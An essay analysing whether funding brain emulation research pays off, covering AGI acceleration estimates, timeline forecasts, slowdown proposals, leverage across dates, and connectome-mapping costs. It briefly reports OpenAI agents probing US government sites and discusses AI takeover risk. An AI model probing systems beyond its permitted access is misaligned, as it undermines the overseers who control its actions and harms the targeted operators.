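Two years would be an enormous price for one project. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the memo behind the sceptics' figure of 0.3 basis points per billion, arrives at a much smaller one. It multiplies the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience (F₁) by the grant's share of the relevant neuroscience. If AGI is N years away, neuroscience accounts for F₁N years of the progress towards it. If relevant neuroscience receives S dollars a year, a grant of G dollars makes up G/(NS) of the total. The grant therefore brings AGI forward by

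F₁N × G/(NS) = F₁ × G/S years.

For a grant of $100 million, the memo gives these values:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Grant as a share of one year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AGI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The 0.8 days in the memo's last row is the total effect, however far away AGI is, because N cancels in the formula. The memo mislabels the row as days per year of timeline.

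The estimate of the first factor comes mostly from history. Out of twenty major innovations in deep learning, the memo credits neuroscience with a direct part in two, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks of 1989, which became standard for recognising images. Five more have weak links to neuroscience. The other thirteen, including the transformer design behind today's language models, have none. The author thinks the most likely value for neuroscience's future share is zero, but uses an average of 3 percent to allow for surprises. The high value is based on a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea worth five years of progress, an average of one year per decade.

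The second factor is less certain than it appears in the table. It assumes that relevant neuroscience receives $1 billion to $2 billion a year, but elsewhere the memo gives a range of $2 billion to $4 billion. The memo also cites an estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues of only about $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. Using the $0.5 billion figure raises the central result to 2.2 days.

A bigger weakness is that the estimate extrapolates from the past. Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but he thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough to offer much. The historical record fits his explanation as well as it fits the memo's. If he is right, neuroscience's contribution to AI could rise steeply as emulation came closer to working, and an average over past decades would not predict that rise. The estimate also treats a dollar spent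 on emulation like any other neuroscience dollar, whereas Benson-Tilsen thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon. If a dollar spent on emulation hastened AI ten times as much as other neuroscience funding, the central figure would be 8 days.

The memo calls an effect of about a day "essentially negligible", but it also estimates a tiny benefit from the same $100 million, 0.03 basis points of existential risk. If bringing AGI forward by a year adds one percentage point of existential risk, 0.8 days adds about 0.22 basis points, seven times the benefit. The grant does more good than harm only if a year's acceleration adds less than about 14 basis points. In the more generous insurance example, where $5 billion removed 5 basis points, the limit is about 46 basis points. Many people who worry about AI would put the risk from a year's acceleration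 well above either limit, so a funder shouldn't ignore even a day's acceleration.

### A company looking for the brain's algorithm

Benson-Tilsen's example of someone who would use partial results is Flourish, a start-up that became widely known in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the company raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Other investors include Alphabet's venture fund GV. Flourish wants to build AI that needs far less power than language models do. One of its founders, the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, formerly ran Meta's work on neural interfaces. bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026) reports that he is aiming for a synthetic brain that runs on 50 watts or less and keeps learning, though the company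 admits it has no results yet.

The company's method is close to the research that emulation needs. РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* describes a team of more than twenty specialists who are buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, the repeating units of the cortex. They expect a full artificial counterpart to the human brain to take seven to ten years. Before then, they hope to offer a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, a region important for forming memories, so that AI models can learn while in use. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of its neuroscientists as wanting to discover the brain's "core algorithm", and mentions a second group, Astera Neuro, with a similar plan and funding.

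These news accounts all rely on a single report in *Wired*, so they are good evidence of what Flourish intends but weak evidence that it can succeed. Still, the intention supports Benson-Tilsen's argument. The rules of plasticity are the largest gap in today's emulations, and Flourish wants something very similar for its products. A donor who paid for research on plasticity and published the results would help the company for free.

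On the other hand, Flourish's money makes any single donor less important. If Flourish's schedule is right, it will have what it needs between 2033 and 2036, more than a decade before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. A modest public grant would then change the date of the discovery only slightly. The grant could matter more if the problem is harder than Flourish thinks.

### Why the harm falls mainly on late AI

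If language models lead to AGI within a few years, findings about the brain will come too late to speed it up, and emulation research will do little harm or good. If language models stall, developers will need a new method, and the human brain is the only working example of general intelligence. Emulation research would therefore do most of its harm in the long-timeline futures that donors want it to insure against.

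This changes the earlier formula for the chance that a grant puts emulation first. If the grant brings emulation forward by d years and also brings AGI forward by a years, that chance is

F(T) − F(T − d + a).

In the earlier example, $5 billion made emulation arrive in 2055 instead of 2060, and the funder saw a 20 percent chance of AGI arriving after 2055. At the memo's central rate, $5 billion would also hasten AGI by 40 days on average. If all of that speedup falls in the 20 percent of futures where AGI arrives after 2055, AGI comes 200 days sooner in each of them, and the chance that the grant puts emulation first drops from 5 percent to about 4.5 percent. At the memo's high rate, AGI comes 1,000 days sooner in those futures, and the chance drops to about 2.3 percent. In both cases, the grant would still speed up emulation more than AGI, but everyone working on other kinds of safety would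 have less time.

A moratorium complicates this, because it could delay AGI even if present methods work. The same reader who doubted that brain scans would help AI companies thinks emulation would be the safest thing to fund once governments had banned AGI research. Benson-Tilsen replies that emulation research is AGI research. He expects moratoriums to be hard to sustain, partly because people can discover new algorithms with little computing power and without regulators noticing, and publicly funded brain research would give them more to work with. In the sceptics' model, this would raise the monthly risk that a moratorium collapses. A moratorium that also restricted the use of brain-derived algorithms would reduce the danger, but it would be harder to negotiate and enforce.

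The objection applies most strongly to the slow experiments on how neurons compute and change. Supporters of emulation most want to start this work early, but it is also the most likely to show AI developers how brains learn. A funder could pay for maps of the steering circuits now and delay work on plasticity until a moratorium begins. That would be safer, but it would give up much of the head start that justified funding emulation early.

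## Which AI timelines should a funder weigh most?

A timeline should be weighted by its probability multiplied by how much the funder could reduce risk if it came true, so the most likely timeline need not get the most money. Suppose a funder assigns a 60 percent probability to short timelines (AGI within five years), 30 percent to medium ones (five to fifteen years) and 10 percent to long ones. It is comparing three $10 million grants, each useful in only one of these timelines. If its timeline came true, the short-timeline grant would reduce existential risk by 0.1 basis points, the medium-timeline grant by 0.4 and the long-timeline grant by 0.3. Multiplying by the probabilities gives expected reductions of 0.06, 0.12 and 0.03 basis points. The medium-timeline grant is the best buy, although medium timelines are only half as likely as short ones.

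### When forecasters expect AGI

Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder, which is a lower bar than AGI, is AI so useful that a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. The group also moved its medians about a year and a half earlier for its nearest equivalent to AGI, which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

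The AI Futures Project's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), barely changed the group's dates but clarified that the forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Halstead judged the group's model too confident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent.

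The dates moved much further in November. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

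METR's report was the largest of many influences on this change, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they think it very unlikely that these would change the main conclusions. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they fit it to METR's central estimate, and a later date when they also fit it to a slower pace in May.

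Other observers accept the direction of the change but not its size. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows AI down. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters rely too much on benchmarks made of tidy tasks. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems can complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. His data includes little or nothing from Anthropic, so it doesn't directly contradict METR's finding, but it is a good reason not to assume that one company's speedup applies to the whole industry.

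Larger groups of forecasters expect AGI later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a demanding standard for AGI, requiring AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of prediction) in 2047. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools public predictions, was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a weaker version. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work.

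For emulation, the important figure is the probability that remains after about 2045, because Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. Few forecasters publish that figure, but some of it can be worked out:

| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Chance of arrival after 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 | Not given |
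| Halstead, August | Automated coder | Before 2030 | At most 20% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Not given |
| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 | Not given, but under 50% |
| Erdil | All remote work automated | 2045 | About 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June | Better than most professionals in every desk job | 2050, if before 2100 | A little over 60% |

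The last figure comes from halving the panel's 80 percent to get 40 percent, which leaves about 60 percent for AGI arriving after 2050 or not at all this century. A funder who used only the 2050 date would miss the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. Forecasts with early medians can also have long tails. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts had a median of 2030 but put about 10 percent on dates more than 25 years away.

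Recent AI progress counts against the latest predicted dates for AGI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give the panel less weight than its size suggests, though an error over 18 months doesn't show how wrong a forecast for 2050 is, particularly when the last few occupations might be very hard to automate. A probability of 10 to 30 percent for AGI after 2045 seems reasonable. That is enough to keep emulation under consideration, but much less than the panel's figures imply.

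### Could a deliberate slowdown make room for slow research?

A funder needs to adjust forecasts based on full-speed AI development for the chance that someone slows it down. If the funder accepts a 50 percent chance of AGI before 2028 at full speed, and a 20 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the adjusted chance is 40 percent.

Calls for a slowdown became much more prominent in 2026. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked for an extra year or two in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second part with a five-part plan for legislation. OpenAI has suggested tracking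 the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how well they predict text, to help judge how fast AI is advancing.

Companies' actual pauses have been much shorter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, a pause the Associated Press linked to its agents' probing of US government sites. Yet by *AI #197*, Zvi was already describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. The US government doesn't want to impose a longer pause. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, and the safety accord he and six technology companies signed that month is voluntary.

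A delay of a few weeks makes no difference to neuroscience, but a delay of two years might. Consider again the funder who puts a 40 percent chance on AGI within five years and 35 percent on the ten years after that, and suppose that the remaining 25 percent is spread evenly over another 25 years. If AGI arrived two years later in every future, the chance that a project would be ready in time would change as follows:

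| Years until developers can use the result | No delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 92% |
| 6 | 56.5% | 68% |
| 10 | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| 23 | 17% | 19% |

The quick projects gain most because this funder thinks AGI is most likely to arrive in the next few years. The two points that emulation gains in the bottom row are probably too generous as well. Amodei wants to slow work on the systems that companies are building now. If those systems stall anyway and AGI would not have arrived until 2049, a slowdown in 2027 might not delay it.

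A delay of one or two years could therefore matter to early neuroscience results but hardly at all to emulation. On the November forecasts, it might move AGI from 2027 to 2029, which would leave time for interpretability methods and perhaps for fine-tuning on existing brain scans, but not for new recordings or brain maps. Emulation would need a halt lasting decades, or one of a year or more that began once AI could do most of the work, as in the sceptics' moratorium model, and Amodei asked for neither.

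### How leverage changes with the date

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is a research note from January by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor. They describe it as rough. People often argue that short timelines offer more leverage because fewer people will have worked on AI safety by then and the risk of AI taking over is higher. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points but add that longer timelines give people time to gather resources and learn what to do. They also think that preventing a takeover is worth more in some timelines than in others, because the future that follows may be better or worse. For work that aims to prevent a takeover, they calculate leverage in a timeline as

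ΔP × V,

where ΔP is the cut in the probability of takeover, and V is the expected value of the future if no takeover happens. V is measured on a scale from 0, the value of a future after takeover, to 1, the best achievable future.

They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research and development, which could come some time before AGI as defined here. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have achieved it. Progress will then be very fast, few governments will have adopted AI widely, and there will be no binding international agreement. The AI safety community will have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well. If it happens in 2035, China might lead, and today's leading companies may have lost their position, perhaps after an AI winter. Governments and businesses will have had a decade to get used to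 AI at least as capable as today's. If it happens in 2045, the US and China are about equally likely to lead, progress after automation will probably be slower, and safety researchers will have had almost twenty more years to prepare.

To estimate V for each date, Taylor and MacAskill each multiplied four probabilities. All four assume that AI hasn't taken over, and each also assumes success on the ones above it:

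| Probability of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of the world by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Reflecting well on those values and compromising with others | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
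| **Value of the future, as published** | **0.21, 0.27, 0.14** | **0.044, 0.068, 0.043** |

Taylor and MacAskill both give 2035 the highest value. They worry more about sudden progress letting a small group seize power in 2027, and more about an authoritarian government leading by 2045. Taylor's estimates are about three to five times MacAskill's, mostly because she is much more hopeful about people's values. That gap doesn't affect the comparison between dates, which depends only on the ratios between each person's own estimates. A given reduction in takeover risk is worth 29 percent more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 54 percent more on MacAskill's.

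Taylor's last column contains a small error. Her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, so the advantage of 2035 over 2045 is about 75 percent rather than the published 93 percent. The order of the dates stays the same, but the authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first.

These values leave out how much risk a person or a grant can remove. A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly do this, and advises them to concentrate on short timelines. It advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. For work that would improve the future even if AI never threatened to take over, such as preventing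 coups, it tentatively favours dates around 2045.

### Why money and labour differ

Forethought expects a shortage of talent, not money, on short timelines, because an experienced researcher can start on an urgent problem immediately, whereas a funder may first have to train new people or build an organisation if every qualified person already has a job. Over a longer period, a funder can raise spending gradually and let new organisations grow. If progress is slow after AI can do research, the funder may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do it. These would be much easier to add than people, since a company can run many equally skilled copies as soon as one can do the job.

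Resources can also grow in the meantime. MacAskill and Taylor mention that the effective altruism community, which provides much of the funding for AI safety, has grown by about 10 to 25 percent a year. Nine more years at those rates would multiply its size by 2.4 to 7.5. But this growth is a reason to invest or recruit now and spend later, so a focus on 2035 doesn't by itself justify a grant today. Neuroscience is one of the exceptions, because an animal experiment that takes four years must start by 2031 to finish by 2035.

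The difference between money and labour also depends on the size of the fund. Forethought's argument is about how hard it is to spend tens of billions of dollars quickly. A funder with $20 million may still find good people who could use it within a year, so 2035 may not be that funder's best target, even though it would be for a much larger fund.

### What critics of the 2035 focus say

One critic gives full automation of AI research a 25 percent chance within two and a half years and 50 percent within five, and thinks most people should concentrate on short timelines. Short timelines are easier to plan for because the world would still resemble the present one, so researchers know which companies and methods to study. The critic also thinks that risk is higher on short timelines, and that most safety work can achieve more in a riskier world. Finally, the critic expects work for short timelines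 to carry over fairly well if AGI comes later, and thinks work for long timelines tends to carry over less well if AGI comes early.

This last point is a difficulty for neuroscience. An interpretability team hired for 2028 can keep working until 2035, but a half-finished map of a vole's brain is of little use in 2028. Nesov offers a partial defence in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, arguing that people could hand even a very incomplete research agenda to capable AI systems, which would then be more likely to work on it. This makes more sense for theory than for biology. An AI system could continue from a written theory of social drives or a set of recordings, but it would still have to wait for new animals to grow and for tissue to stain.

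A different criticism is that the arrival of AGI is the wrong event to plan around, because people will make important decisions about AI both before and after it. One estimate spreads those decisions over four periods, then multiplies each share by a guess about leverage: 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036, and one third after that. The guesses come from a loose reading of an internal survey at a grantmaker in 2024, and their author admits they could be totally wrong. The last column below replaces them with an invented funder whose money is twice as useful from 2029 to 2036 as before or after:

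| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight with the survey's leverage | Weight for the invented funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 10% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 24% | 34% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 19% | 28% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% |

Both cases use the same probabilities, but the weight on the years before 2029 ranges from 10 to 44 percent. Small differences of opinion about leverage can therefore matter more than disagreements about dates, which get most of the attention. A funder would do better to estimate leverage separately for each kind of grant, since an average from other people's work may not apply.

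Critics also argue that preparing for short timelines leaves more room to adjust. If AGI is far away, a funder who prepared for 2027 will have time to change plans, but one who prepared for 2035 can't recover if AGI arrives in 2027. This is a strong reason to put urgent work first when the later work can wait, but a much weaker one when it can't. Funders should apply the same test here as they would to early emulation research.

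### What a focus on 2035 means for neuroscience

The November forecasts raise the weight on 2027 for funders in general. Suppose a funder gives the 2027 scenario a 50 percent chance and the 2035 scenario 30 percent. On Taylor's figures, 2035 deserves more weight only if the funder's money would remove at least 1.3 times as much risk then as in 2027, since (0.5 × 0.21)/(0.3 × 0.27) ≈ 1.3. On MacAskill's figures, the multiple is about 1.1. Alignment grants that can start at once might well not meet this condition, but almost any neuroscience grant does, because a laboratory funded now would contribute next to nothing by the end of 2027.

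Shorter timelines are thus a reason to spend less on neuroscience and more on work that is quicker to use, but they are not a reason to prefer emulation to other neuroscience. Counting from the end of 2026, a project aimed at 2035 has nine years to produce a result and get developers to adopt it. Fine-tuning on new brain recordings and sensory digital twins, which would take five to eight years each, would fit. Reward design based on maps of small mammals' brains, which would take six to thirteen years, would fit only if the work went well. On Schons's optimistic date, a human emulation would arrive too late even for the 2045 scenario, unless progress after automation were slow enough to leave it several more years.

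## How much extra progress more money buys: researchers, equipment and other funders

A project that would finish by 2035 is still a poor buy if extra money hardly speeds it up, or if somebody else would have paid for it anyway. Funders often handle the first problem with the logarithmic model, which assumes that each doubling of a field's spending adds the same benefit. If a field has spent S dollars, a grant of G dollars adds

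k × log₂(1 + G/S),

where k is the benefit of one doubling.

The usual justification is that funders don't know how hard a problem is. A funder might know only that a problem will cost between $10 million and $10 billion to solve, a range of about ten doublings. If the funder has no reason to favour any of them, each doubling has about a 10 percent chance of solving the problem, so going from $10 million to $20 million raises the chance of solving it as much as going from $5 billion to $10 billion. Sensible funders also pay for the best projects first, which explains why returns fall but not why each doubling should buy the same amount of progress.

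The logarithmic model lets us check the earlier guess that the next dollar spent on alignment research might achieve a tenth as much as the average dollar so far. With middling inputs, $770 million of spending had removed 14 basis points of risk, an average of 18 per billion. In the model, the next dollar achieves 1/ln(S/S₀) of the average, where S is total spending so far and S₀ is the spending at which benefits began. If S₀ was $1 million, that fraction is 1/ln(770), or about 15 percent, which gives 2.7 basis points per billion. This is about nine times the sceptics' figure of 0.3 for emulation, while the average of 18 is sixty times that figure.

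The sceptics assume that emulation grants run into diminishing returns much sooner. By their guess, raising a grant from $10 million to $100 million only doubles the time it saves, from 0.15 months to 0.3. Their figures follow a logarithmic curve quite closely, but the curve starts at about $1 million, as if almost nobody else were spending. Yet they also expect the field to spend $250 million over the next five years. The last column below starts from that sum and keeps their figure for a $100 million grant:

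| Grant | Months saved, sceptics' guess | Months saved, starting from $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 | 0.035 |
| $100 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 1.4 |

On the second curve, a $10 million grant returns about 0.35 basis points per billion instead of 1.5, and a $1 billion grant returns 0.14 instead of 0.05. Small grants therefore lose most of their apparent advantage, unless the funder picks unusually good projects. The sceptics do have a reason to expect less from the $1 billion grant, since such a small field couldn't spend it well in the time available.

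### Where returns rise before they fall

The logarithmic model works badly for a field that hasn't yet bought its basic equipment, because half a scanning line can't map anything. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists projects by minimum cost. About $100,000 pays for workshops or a catalogue of existing data, and $1 million pays for labelling perhaps 100 kinds of molecule in brain tissue. $10 million could pay for imaging and tracing ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or for recording and then scanning 5 to 20 insects. A first mouse connectome would cost at least $100 million. A laboratory that gets $6 million for a $10 million project may end up with images that nobody has traced.

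Experiments on how neurons change show the same pattern. Measuring 10,000 lab-grown neurons would cost about $5 million, or $500 each. Measuring a million would cost $100 each, because the lab must buy a microscope and an automated system for growing cells in either case. Researchers have fitted detailed models of single signalling pathways to 1,000 to 10,000 measurements, so $5 million could plausibly produce one such model. The equipment alone costs at least $2 million, so $1 million might produce nothing.

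Mapping a second brain is also much cheaper than mapping the first. In his Asimov Press essay, Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars (though elsewhere in the essay he says about $100 million) and each later one to cost tens of millions, since the microscopes are already paid for. Marblestone and Payne's budget of $150 million for five brains therefore leaves little room for the extra expense of the first.

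A funder with $3 million can reasonably either join other donors to reach the minimum budget for a large project or choose work that needs less money, such as fellowships and the analysis of existing recordings.

### How large the fields are

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and probably under 5,000 if neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. They also claim in their summary that everyone focused specifically on emulation could fit in one workshop room, which suggests far fewer than 500. The sceptics' guess that the field spends in the low tens of millions of dollars a year also fits the smaller count better, because 500 full-time researchers at $100,000 each would cost $50 million, excluding equipment.

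Estimates of spending on basic neuroscience range from $0.5 billion to $4 billion a year, mostly because people count different things. The lowest is an average over the past 20 years, and the summary by Zanichelli and colleagues gives no source for it. It seems too low for present spending, since the BRAIN Initiative, just one programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had $680 million in 2023, though some of that went to devices for patients. The sceptics' estimate of $1 billion to $2 billion covers only research on how brains compute, including connectomics and the physics of single cells. Their higher range came from the AI model that helped them. All of neuroscience, including research on diseases, receives about $30 billion a year.

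For AI safety, NunoSempere's assumptions about headcount and pay imply annual spending of $21 million to $1.5 billion. His middle values, 1,700 people at $100,000 each, imply $170 million. This total includes policy work and probably misses some of what AI companies spend on computing. Staffing also varies within the field. Dickens cites a count of LinkedIn profiles that found three times as many people researching AI governance as advocating for it.

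The table treats one year's spending as S and shows how many doublings an extra $10 million a year would buy:

| Field | Assumed spending a year | Doublings bought |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | $30 million | 0.42 |
| AI safety | $170 million | 0.08 |
| Basic neuroscience | $2 billion | 0.007 |

By this measure, the money expands emulation research about five times as much as AI safety research. AI safety research is still the better choice if doubling it would be worth more than five times as much as doubling emulation research. That is almost certainly the case for a funder who expects AGI within fifteen years, because emulation would very probably arrive too late.

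The result in the bottom row depends on how broadly the funder defines the field, and a narrower definition makes it less discouraging. Only a handful of laboratories map the circuits behind social drives, and most of the $2 billion goes to work that would never produce such a map. In alignment, too, a grant for neuroscience methods in interpretability enters a much smaller field than AI safety as a whole.

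### What money can and can't speed up

Some work goes faster with more machines, and some takes the same time however many there are. If imaging takes W microscope-years, a laboratory has m microscopes, and the other steps take F years, the project takes

W/m + F years.

The Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse brain needed 20 electron microscopes for about five years, so W is about 100 microscope-years. Suppose F is a year and a half, for preparing tissue, training staff and repeating a failed step. The project then takes six and a half years with 20 microscopes, four with 40, and two with 200. The first 20 extra microscopes save two and a half years, while the next 160 cost eight times as much and save only two years.

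A human scan divides in the same way. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block takes four or five days to prepare and image, but only 1.5 to 2.5 hours of a technician's attention. For most of the remaining time, gels are setting or chemicals are soaking in. A staff of 1,000 to 2,000 could process all the blocks in a year. A larger staff could process more blocks at once, but each block would still take four or five days.

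More money would increase the supply of microscopes only slowly. A one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes of a design that doesn't exist yet, and manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable instruments a year. At 400 a year, production would take forty years. New factories could shorten that a great deal, but suppliers of cameras and lasers would also have to expand.

Adding skilled researchers is harder than adding microscopes. If emulation has 500 skilled researchers and each can train one newcomer every three years, the field needs six years to reach 2,000 through training alone, whatever its budget. It could grow faster by hiring from neighbouring fields, which have more researchers, many of whom already know how to prepare tissue or model neurons. But that would take them away from other brain research, some of which emulation relies on.

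This is why the sceptics expect almost nothing from emulation grants if AGI arrives within five years. A billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times what they think the field spends in a year, and hiring and building would take up much of the first few years. These constraints matter less for early neuroscience results, since a study that fine-tunes a model on existing brain scans needs only a few researchers and some computing.

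### Cheaper tracing, and whether to wait for it

Tracing neurons has become cheaper faster than any other part of brain mapping. People have to find and fix the software's split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and its merge errors, which join two neurons into one. Schons reports that checking a fruit fly neuron takes a person 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which is far larger and more branched, can take 40 hours or more. E11 Bio (2024), which promotes replacing this work with barcodes, put checking at over 95 percent of the cost of a large project.

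The eightyfold saving from Google's PATHFINDER tool would reduce the Wellcome Trust's estimate for checking a mouse brain to between $90 million and $260 million. The same team later added artificial neuron shapes to PATHFINDER's training data (Januszewski and Rieger 2026, *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*). This cut errors by 4.4 percent, which they say would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain. If checking time is proportional to errors, the whole job would take about 3,600 person-years, or $180 million at $50,000 a year, which is within that range. However, the two estimates aren't independent, and both extrapolate from small samples of mouse cortex to an entire brain.

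If they are right, checking would no longer be the largest expense. In E11 Bio's version of the Wellcome estimate, imaging costs $300 million and the computer processing that precedes the checking costs $800 million. Newer methods need about a hundredth of the computing for the tracing itself, so the $800 million figure is probably far too high now. Still, further improvements in checking would save much less than the first eightyfold gain.

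Other groups have automated parts of the job. In *Autoproof* (2025), Huang, Katz and colleagues trained a program on corrections people had already made to the male fly map. They estimate that it would keep 90 percent of the value of one checking procedure at a fifth of the cost. It also attached 200,000 stray fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years, but this completed only another 1.3 percent of the map's connections. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a smaller gain, a 33 percent cut in manual checking time on one dataset.

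*ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 716,000 decisions by expert checkers across four species. A model trained on them matched human accuracy at correcting split errors and spotting merge errors. But accuracy falls on tissue unlike the training data, and it has to be extremely high because one merge error can corrupt every circuit that includes the neuron. People made about three million corrections to the female fly map, and a program that was right 95 percent of the time would get 150,000 of those wrong.

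General-purpose AI can't yet replace the specialised tools without fine-tuning. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can read both images and text on proofreading decisions. Before fine-tuning, most of the open models did no better than guessing, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored between 57 and 73 percent on split and merge errors. After fine-tuning on the full set of decisions, the best open model reached 95 percent on split errors and 91 percent on merge errors, about the same as a specialised network.

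In a smaller test, they trained models only on mouse and fly tissue and then tried them on human tissue. The best model judged 77 percent of merge errors correctly, against 67 percent for the best specialised network. The benchmark's standard test set has only 60 such cases from human tissue, so this lead could easily be luck. Even if the lead is real, a tool that is wrong almost a quarter of the time still needs people to check its output.

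The faster costs fall, the stronger the case for waiting. The cost of mapping a neuron has halved roughly every five years since 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals. To reach the projected $1 by 2030, it would have to halve about every nine months. A donor who waits five years would get twice as much mapping for the same money at the historical rate, and about a hundred times as much at the projected rate.

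Waiting is clearly right for most of a human scan, which nobody needs for decades. The choice is less clear for maps of small mammals' reward circuits, which are meant to influence AI in the 2030s. For the funder who puts a 40 percent chance on AGI within five years, a ten-year project has a 42.5 percent chance of being ready in time. Delaying it by eighteen months lowers that to about 37 percent, a loss of roughly an eighth. At the historical rate, mapping costs would fall by about a fifth over the same period. If mapping is half the budget, the whole project would get only a tenth cheaper, so waiting isn't worth it. At the projected rate, mapping would cost a quarter as much, and waiting would clearly be worthwhile.

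A funder could avoid some of this gamble by paying now for the software's training data. Autoproof and the model by Brown and colleagues both depend on corrections that people made by hand, mostly to data from flies and mice. Expert corrections to data from the human brain or the hypothalamus would help whoever maps these tissues later, and they cost far less than a map.

### Who else would pay

The BRAIN Initiative is the most obvious other funder, but its budget has become very unstable. Part of it comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which promised fixed sums for a limited number of years. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, that money was due to run out after the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September.

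| Fiscal year | BRAIN Initiative budget |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $680 million |
| 2024 | $402 million |
| 2025 | $321 million |
| 2026 | $429 million |
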